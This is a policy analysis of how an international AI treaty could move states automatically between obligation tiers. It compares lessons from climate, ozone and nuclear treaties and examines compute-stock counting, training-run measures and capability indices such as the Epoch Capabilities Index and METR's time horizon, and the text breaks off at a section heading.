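# Designing automatic graduation between capability tiers in an AI treaty

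## What automatic graduation would do, and what exists today

Automatic graduation is a treaty rule that moves a state into a stricter class of obligations once a measured quantity crosses a threshold the parties set in advance. The term comes from development policy, where a country that grows richer "graduates" from the United Nations list of least developed countries and in time loses the aid terms and trade preferences that go with it. In an AI treaty, the measured quantity would be a proxy for AI capability, such as the number of specialised chips in a state or the performance of its best model.

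A tier is a class of states that carry the same obligations. An indicator is the quantity measured, and a trigger is the full rule that turns readings of the indicator into a change of tier. Graduation is a move to stricter obligations, and reverse graduation is a move to lighter ones. Reclassification is self-executing if it takes effect as soon as the state meets the criteria, with no vote and no new act of consent by that state.

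Developers train an AI model by running data through a very large network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total FLOP it takes. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. A limit in FLOP therefore caps the total computation a project can use, however slowly it runs, while a limit in FLOP/s caps how fast a machine can be, whatever it is running.

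Chips differ in capacity, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that speed, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A state's national compute stock is the AI computing capacity attributed to it in H100-equivalents, and the total depends heavily on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. Frontier lag is the number of months by which a state's best model trails the best model in the world.

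### Why sort states at all

A treaty that aims to limit dangerous AI development needs nearly every state to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It predicted that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail when the next closest actor caught up, probably within a couple of years.

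The most important duties in an AI treaty are intrusive. Inspectors in data centres cost money and expose commercial and military secrets, and there is little reason to send them to a country with a few hundred chips. Identical duties for everyone would be too light for the leaders or too heavy for everybody else. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international forum, lists the disparity in countries' AI development among the main obstacles to consensus, because countries differ in their capacity to take part and in what they want from the institutions. Tiers are one way to accommodate these differences.

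The "couple of years" in the estimate by Scher and colleagues is also an argument for letting states move between tiers. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took more than seven years to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, states could already be in the wrong tiers when it took effect.

### Lists, self-selection and measured criteria

Drafters can assign states to tiers by naming the states in a list, letting each state choose its tier, or testing each state against a measured criterion.

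The UN climate convention of 1992 assigned some obligations by listing countries in annexes. Annex I listed the industrialised countries, which were the members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies) and the countries of the former Soviet bloc. These countries took on specific commitments to limit emissions. Annex II listed only the OECD members, which also had to help pay for action in developing countries. Turkey was listed in both annexes because it belonged to the OECD, although it was much poorer than most of the other members. It stayed out of the convention rather than accept the listing. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting Turkey from both annexes, but the parties could not agree. Turkey then offered to stay in Annex I if it could leave Annex II. The parties accepted this at Marrakesh in 2001 and recognised Turkey's "special circumstances", and Turkey joined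 the convention in 2004. It later asked to leave Annex I as well, but did not succeed.

The list also became outdated as other states developed. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s, and Singapore and Qatar became very rich, but none of them entered Annex I. The convention provided for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but any change needed the approval of the state concerned. States will complain about a listing that is too strict, as Turkey did, but have every reason to keep quiet about one that is too lenient. An AI treaty would have the same problem, and its lists would become outdated much faster. Turkey's case took about four years from proposal to decision, and a compute stock that doubles every seven months grows more than a hundredfold in that time.

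The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the annexes. It keeps the words "developed" and "developing" but does not define them. Each state writes its own climate target, and each new target should go further than the last. Developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across the whole economy, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time, in light of their circumstances. Countries' commitments therefore differ by degree, and the differences change as states revise their plans. States also largely choose which group they belong to. When Turkey ratified in 2021, it declared that it would implement the agreement as a developing country, although it was still listed in Annex I of the parent convention.

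This looseness helped bring almost every state into the Paris Agreement, but it suits AI less well. The states whose move to a stricter tier matters most are those nearing the frontier, and they also have the most to lose by volunteering.

Measured criteria remove that choice. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a developing country could delay its controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled substances. But some criteria stop working over time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date limits the category to five countries, so India did not become the sixth when it exploded a device in 1974.

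A measured criterion makes graduation depend entirely on the measurement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a related problem, when parties might relax a shared limit on training compute. He finds that a condition anyone can check without dispute will often be a poor guide to the underlying risk. He also expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting the condition regardless of its purpose. A graduation trigger would reverse that incentive, so states and firms would try to keep the measured value below the threshold.

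### What the AI proposals contain

The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and sets no capability threshold. Its risk provisions cover AI systems in general. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight jurisdictions in its sample had negotiated or signed the convention, and that none of them took on an obligation aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

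Unofficial drafts go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals from researchers and advocacy groups in July 2026. Four concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). Each prohibits some activity above a strict threshold, and three also require a licence or monitoring above a lower one.

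| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing capacity licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no line | no line | no line |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | no line | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
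| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The strict training thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which their draft would have prohibited and the other three would have allowed. If each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed thresholds for prohibition are equivalent to about 10,000 chips for Miotti and colleagues and about 100,000 for Aguirre.

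The limit of 16 H100s serves a different purpose from those much larger figures. Scher and colleagues would use it to forbid larger concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about 18 days to reach the draft's monitoring line and nearly five years to reach its prohibition. A developer who stayed within the chip limit could therefore cross the monitoring line fairly easily, but would find it very hard to reach the prohibited range on a single site.

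All of these lines govern activities rather than classify states. Under *A Narrow Path*, a company in Brazil that plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a licence, but Brazil's own obligations don't change. Where Scher and colleagues do distinguish between states, they use a short fixed list of names to allocate decision-making power. The United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states may join later.

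Other recent work contains only parts of the idea. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has tiers and a rule for assigning them, under which the highest result on any of four axes decides the tier, but it sorts AI systems rather than states. Finke's relaxation conditions would change obligations over time, but for every signatory at once. The closest thing to tiers of states in actual AI policy was a US export rule of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. The rule assigned countries by name and was not part of a treaty, and the US Commerce Department announced its withdrawal that May.

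Nobody appears to have published a worked-out rule for reclassifying states under an AI treaty as their capability changes. A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no draft treaty that does this, though one search could have missed a draft, especially an unpublished government text. Most of the evidence on how to design such a rule therefore has to come from other treaties and from threshold rules in fields such as banking.

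### The political position in December 2026

Governments are talking about AI risk more than they were a year ago, but they are not close to a treaty with tiers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times during the year. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to open a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The plans for the dialogue included an exchange of methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After their November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent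 announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That dispute would complicate any count of national compute stocks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described that November in *What's In A Name?*, is a set of voluntary commitments and places no treaty obligations on any state.

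### A model treaty and three states

An invented treaty with basic, middle and upper tiers helps illustrate the design choices. States in the basic tier must report their large data centres. Those in the middle tier must also license large training runs, and those in the upper tier must do both and admit international inspectors. A state enters the upper tier when its national compute stock reaches 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. The example doesn't specify a threshold for the middle tier because the hard cases all involve the upper tier.

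The upper tier's threshold of one million H100-equivalents is high, but a single construction project could take a state there from almost nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. At that ratio, one million would draw about one gigawatt, as much as a single very large data-centre site.

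Three invented states will test the rule.

State A has 400,000 H100-equivalents, and its stock doubles every 7 months. If that pace holds, A will cross the upper line in a little over nine months and have about 1.3 million three months later. Few would dispute that A will soon belong in the upper tier, but a treaty body that collects figures once a year and then deliberates for six months would reach its decision long after A had crossed the line.

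State B hosts 1,200,000 H100-equivalents, but foreign firms use 95% of that capacity, and B trains no large models. B already exceeds the upper tier's threshold if chips are counted by location, but it has only 60,000, or 6% of the threshold, if they are counted by who uses them. Treating B as a leading AI power would be a mistake, but the lower figure is not obviously the right one, because inspectors may well need access to the buildings in B whoever runs the chips.

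State C has 150,000 H100-equivalents at home and rents another 500,000 abroad. The total of 650,000 is well below the upper line, and a count by location would assign the rented chips to the countries that house them. A test based only on compute would therefore leave C with the lighter obligations, even though its best model is only 3 months behind the frontier.

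## Measuring computing power: national stock and largest training run

Computing power, or compute, is the obvious first indicator to consider because AI laws and draft treaties already use it to set limits. A treaty could measure either a state's compute stock or the largest training run by its developers. The two measures can differ widely, since a country may host many chips without training a large model on any of them.

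### From a list of chips to H100-equivalents

Calculating a national stock starts with counting chips by model. No public register of AI chips exists, so analysts work from sales. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips each major designer has sold or shipped, by model and period. Exact sales numbers are often unavailable, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes the inputs as financial reports and analysts' estimates. A treaty could make the count more accurate by requiring owners to declare their chips.

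The analyst then multiplies the count of each type of chip by a conversion factor, which is that chip's speed divided by the speed of an H100. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Shipments had risen by about 65% since the previous quarter, but their computing capacity had doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Counting chips alone would have understated the increase in capacity by about a third.

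The conversion factor depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits), and they perform more operations per second on the shorter formats, but with less precision. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and a finished model can often run on 4-bit numbers. Older chips have no circuits for the shortest formats.

Suppose State A's 400,000 H100-equivalents consist of three generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the H100 at 989 trillion and the B200 at 2,250 trillion. The fastest floating-point format is 16-bit on the A100, 8-bit on the H100 (1,979 trillion operations a second) and 4-bit on the B200 (9,000 trillion).

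| Chip | Number in State A | Factor, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | Factor, fastest format | H100-equivalents, fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 125,000 | 0.32 | 40,000 | 0.16 | 20,000 |
| H100 | 130,000 | 1.0 | 130,000 | 1.0 | 130,000 |
| B200 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 230,000 | 4.5 | 450,000 |
| Total | 355,000 | | 400,000 | | 600,000 |

State A's stock grows by half between the two calculations without any new chips. The treaty therefore has to name the format, and preferably list the factors in an annex. It should also say which of a manufacturer's ratings to use, because Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high as the ones above, which a chip reaches only if half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros.

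Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip handles inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inference often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100, so the two count as equal by arithmetic speed. But the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of fast memory instead of five, and they are of a more advanced type, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank).

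*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A state that started with 400,000 units on both measures and grew at those rates would reach one million after about seven months on the inference measure and eleven and a half months on the 8-bit measure. This four-month gap matters because AI models a few months apart differ noticeably.

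A drafter who wants one number should probably use 16-bit or 8-bit speed, because the calculation is simple and any engineer can repeat it from a data sheet. Inference capacity is also worth reporting, but the methods for measuring it are new and the parties to a treaty would have to revise them often.

### Location, owner and user

The last step is to assign each chip to a state. For States B and C, this assignment changes the total far more than the choice of number format does.

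| Attribution rule | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | 1,200,000 | 150,000 |
| Who owns it | 60,000 to 1,200,000 | 150,000, if local firms own all the chips at home |
| Who uses it | 60,000 | 650,000 |

If chips are counted by owner, State B's total could fall almost anywhere in that range. If a local company owns the data centres and leases them to foreign firms, B has 1,200,000 H100-equivalents. If the foreign firms bought the chips themselves, B may have only 60,000. The buildings, the machines and the work they do are the same in both cases, and a firm could switch from one arrangement to the other through a sale and lease-back.

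An owner rule would also assign most of the world's AI compute to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of it at the end of 2025. The rule would count all of that as American, including the chips in the companies' foreign data centres. It would be a poor measure of who trains models, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies.

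When Chinese developers use chips abroad, the three rules can assign the same chips to different countries. China's Tencent will have access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). A rule based on location would assign those chips to Indonesia, one based on the user would assign them to China, and one based on ownership would assign them to Britain if Nscale owns the chips.

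ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign cloud capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure alone equals the model treaty's threshold for the upper tier. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60%.

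US rules shaped this market, and they are changing. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but when Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in April 2026, US export controls generally permitted Chinese customers to rent the same chips abroad, subject to sanctions screening and limits on end use. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August. Nvidia then imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Chinese firms reacted by trying to reserve foreign capacity before Washington tightened its rules, according to a Reuters report that cited three unnamed people, as summarized in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

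A total based on users could swing widely from one quarter to the next, because a customer can end a lease much faster than anyone can build or empty a data centre. A state close to a threshold could ask its companies to let some contracts lapse before the measurement. A treaty could limit this by counting the chip-hours a state's firms used over a year. The records may be easier to get than they sound, because Nvidia's quota can work only if cloud companies know which customers are Chinese, and a treaty would need the same information.

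The treaty would also need to define "user". *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models to spread. If a bank in Ohio rents American chips to run a Chinese model, the bank decides what the chips do, and the model's developer may not know about it. Counting those chips as Chinese would make little sense. The user should be the organisation that controls the work on the chip, traced through subsidiaries and resellers to the company at the top.

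Counting chips by location suits duties attached to buildings, such as admitting inspectors to State B's data centres. Duties to license training or test models fall on the developer, so for those chips should be counted by user, and State C should have to answer for all 650,000 H100-equivalents it uses. The model treaty puts both kinds of duty in one tier, so a trigger with a single attribution rule would misclassify either B or C. Measuring and publishing stock both by location and by use avoids having to choose at this stage. A chip rented across borders would then appear in two states' totals, which does no harm when the treaty compares each state with a fixed threshold but would distort any calculation of world shares.

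### Country shares and how analysts estimate them

The most recent public figures on national shares come from Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip imports, released on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records. It shows that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so analysts can follow exports from there. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same analysis that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number.

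China had 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on less powerful chip models and to export controls. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing capacity by region, puts China's share at about 11% when measured in gigawatts of power consumption. That figure is based on data about owners, so the choice of unit does not explain all of the difference.

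These shares measure the computing power each country has acquired, counted by location. This can differ from the national stock because chips fail and owners retire or resell them. Import records also leave out capacity rented abroad, so the 10% for China excludes the million H100-equivalents that its companies reportedly use through foreign clouds.

Smuggling is harder to correct for. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December that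 more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the rough ratio behind the model treaty's threshold, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range.

The uncertainty range for smuggled chips alone thus extends from well below the model treaty's upper threshold of one million H100-equivalents to well above it. China is an extreme case because export controls give buyers a reason to hide their purchases, but an AI treaty would give every state near a threshold a reason to do the same. Outside estimates can show that the United States is far ahead of China, but not whether a state has 950,000 H100-equivalents or 1,050,000. A self-executing trigger would therefore have to rest on declarations that inspectors can check.

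Older estimates of each country's share of computing power are now mainly of historical interest. They came from lists of known AI clusters, which researchers compiled from company announcements, news reports and other public traces. In March 2025, one such list covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and put the United States at about 75% and China at about 15%. The American share is close to the one in the customs data, but coverage was uneven, and a country that disclosed little about its clusters would appear to have less computing power than it did. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they included only verified systems.

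### What counts as one training run

The largest training run is a narrower measure. It is the most computation, in FLOP, that a state's developers have used to train a single model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for individual models, and the withdrawn US chip-export rule of January 2025 used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). An AI treaty could place a state in the upper tier once one of its developers trained a model above such a threshold.

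Engineers can estimate the size of a training run from the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

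That covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, but developers today do much more. Suppose that an older model of the same size generated all 20 trillion tokens as synthetic data. Generating text requires only predictions, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this stage takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total including pretraining is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds 10²⁶ even though no single stage does.

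A treaty that counted only pretraining would miss a growing part of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is also hard to account for, because much of its computation consists of the model generating attempts at tasks. On the chips this looks like inference, and a developer could report it as inference.

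The preamble to the EU AI Act offers a workable definition, which counts all computation for activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A treaty could adopt that wording and add reinforcement learning by name. It would also need a rule for new versions of an old model, since a developer could otherwise reach any size in a series of small steps. The simplest rule would count the old model's total toward the new one's.

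Distillation is harder to count. A developer who distils a model trains it on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gains some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The practice is common. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) mentions that the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3, and describes Chinese organisations doing it at scale without the American developers' permission. Adding the stronger model's training to the weaker one's total could make a student's small project count as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but leaving it out could let a state come close to the frontier without ever reporting a large run. Leaving it out is probably the better choice, because nobody can reliably trace which models' outputs went into a training set, although the indicator will then always miss ability gained through distillation.

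The size of the largest training run also doesn't measure a state's capacity for inference after a model's release. If two states have each trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the one with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of its model, for research, cyber operations or anything else.

Alternatively, each AI company could log all its workloads in chip-hours and classify them by type, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their illustration, research and development to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Such a log would capture reinforcement learning, failed experiments and inference, and nobody would have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further auditing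 could limit the error to about 6%. They designed the scheme for companies, but a treaty body could add up the logs of all the companies in a state. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

### How far to rely on compute

Chips are physical objects that draw power and sit in buildings, so inspectors can count them. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. A compute-based indicator can therefore give warning before a dangerous capability exists. It also tracks capability to some extent. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that greater capability brings greater risk.

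They also say that regulators should update compute thresholds and supplement them with other measures, and they see a threshold as a first filter for picking out models for closer examination. Under automatic graduation, however, crossing the threshold would by itself bring licensing duties and foreign inspectors.

Evidence from December 2026 makes compute harder to trust as an indicator. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. This undermines one of the usual arguments for using the largest training run as an indicator, that outsiders can measure it, because they had evidently been unable to measure it well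 even for some of the world's most closely watched models.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning and looked like bad news for most international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Chips outside the monitored clusters, backslashN argued, might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not all, so the strongest may well have used more.

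Nesov's caveat matters for a threshold on single runs, but a country far below the model treaty's upper threshold for national stock could still perform 10²⁶ operations within months. About 32,000 H100s, roughly 3% of that threshold, can do it in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. State C could do it in 19 days on its chips at home, and in under six on the chips it rents. State B's local firms, with their 60,000 H100-equivalents, would need seven weeks.

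Besides the final training run, developers of a frontier model need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving paying customers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But State B's firms could perform 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks without knowing how to turn them into a good model. A large stock does show that a state could do a lot of research and run many copies of a model, which is a good reason to count it even if no single run needs a million chips.

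National stock can also overstate the frontier AI work a state is doing now, because much of it has nothing to do with frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total is probably under half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. However, the owners of the remaining chips could redirect some of them to training if they had the staff and the software, so it would be unwise for a treaty to ignore that capacity.

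A drafter could try to catch State C by lowering the upper line to 32,000 H100-equivalents, the number that can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. At a kilowatt each, those chips would draw about 32 megawatts, so a country could enter the strictest tier by hosting one medium-sized data centre. Lowering the threshold this far would impose inspections on states that have never trained a serious model, and it would still not measure how good State C's best model is.

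## Measuring what a state's best models can do

Testing the models themselves would catch State C, whose best model is only three months behind the frontier although its compute is well below the upper line, but the results would come later than a chip count. Three measures are developed enough to consider. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, the time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers built them to track models and companies, so a treaty would also need rules for turning a model's score into a score for a state.

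### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because they become saturated, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every valid question correctly would score only about 93%. A treaty that adopted MMLU as an indicator in 2020 would have needed a new one about four years later.

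The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

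The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steeper slope makes scores rise faster as capability increases. In the paper's units, GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 39% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5.

The analyst knows the scores and estimates the other three quantities with a program that adjusts them until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took no test in common, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

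The index can therefore outlive any single benchmark, but each new fit can change old scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's move to a different statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) then showed that the results depend on which slightly lower number the analyst substitutes for a perfect score. The substitution is necessary because, under the formula, only an infinitely capable model scores 100%. Revising the method could change a state's tier, so a treaty should fix the version of the index it uses and adopt new versions only on set dates.

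Ho and colleagues also concede that one number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did the opposite. So a state whose developers concentrated on hacking tools might have an unremarkable overall score.

A diplomat also can't tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

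### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects tasks, most of them in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model then attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) set out in March, a curve relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

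p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the index's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The two measures largely agree, as Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

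METR published its latest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) added much longer tasks and found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a higher figure from The Information of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. A treaty would have to name the exact set of tasks to avoid having two such figures.

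The update also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher for three days.

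The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but a little over one hour at 80%. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explained that the model had nearly saturated the tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the task set only that January, but just 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or longer. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 12-hour estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

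Longer tasks help with saturation, but they are harder to time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model measured at 27 hours, the horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The same analysis found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a 24-hour threshold.

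The same multiple of the time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tiers spaced evenly on METR's chart would therefore not be spaced evenly in difficulty.

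### Pretraining loss and the debate over limits

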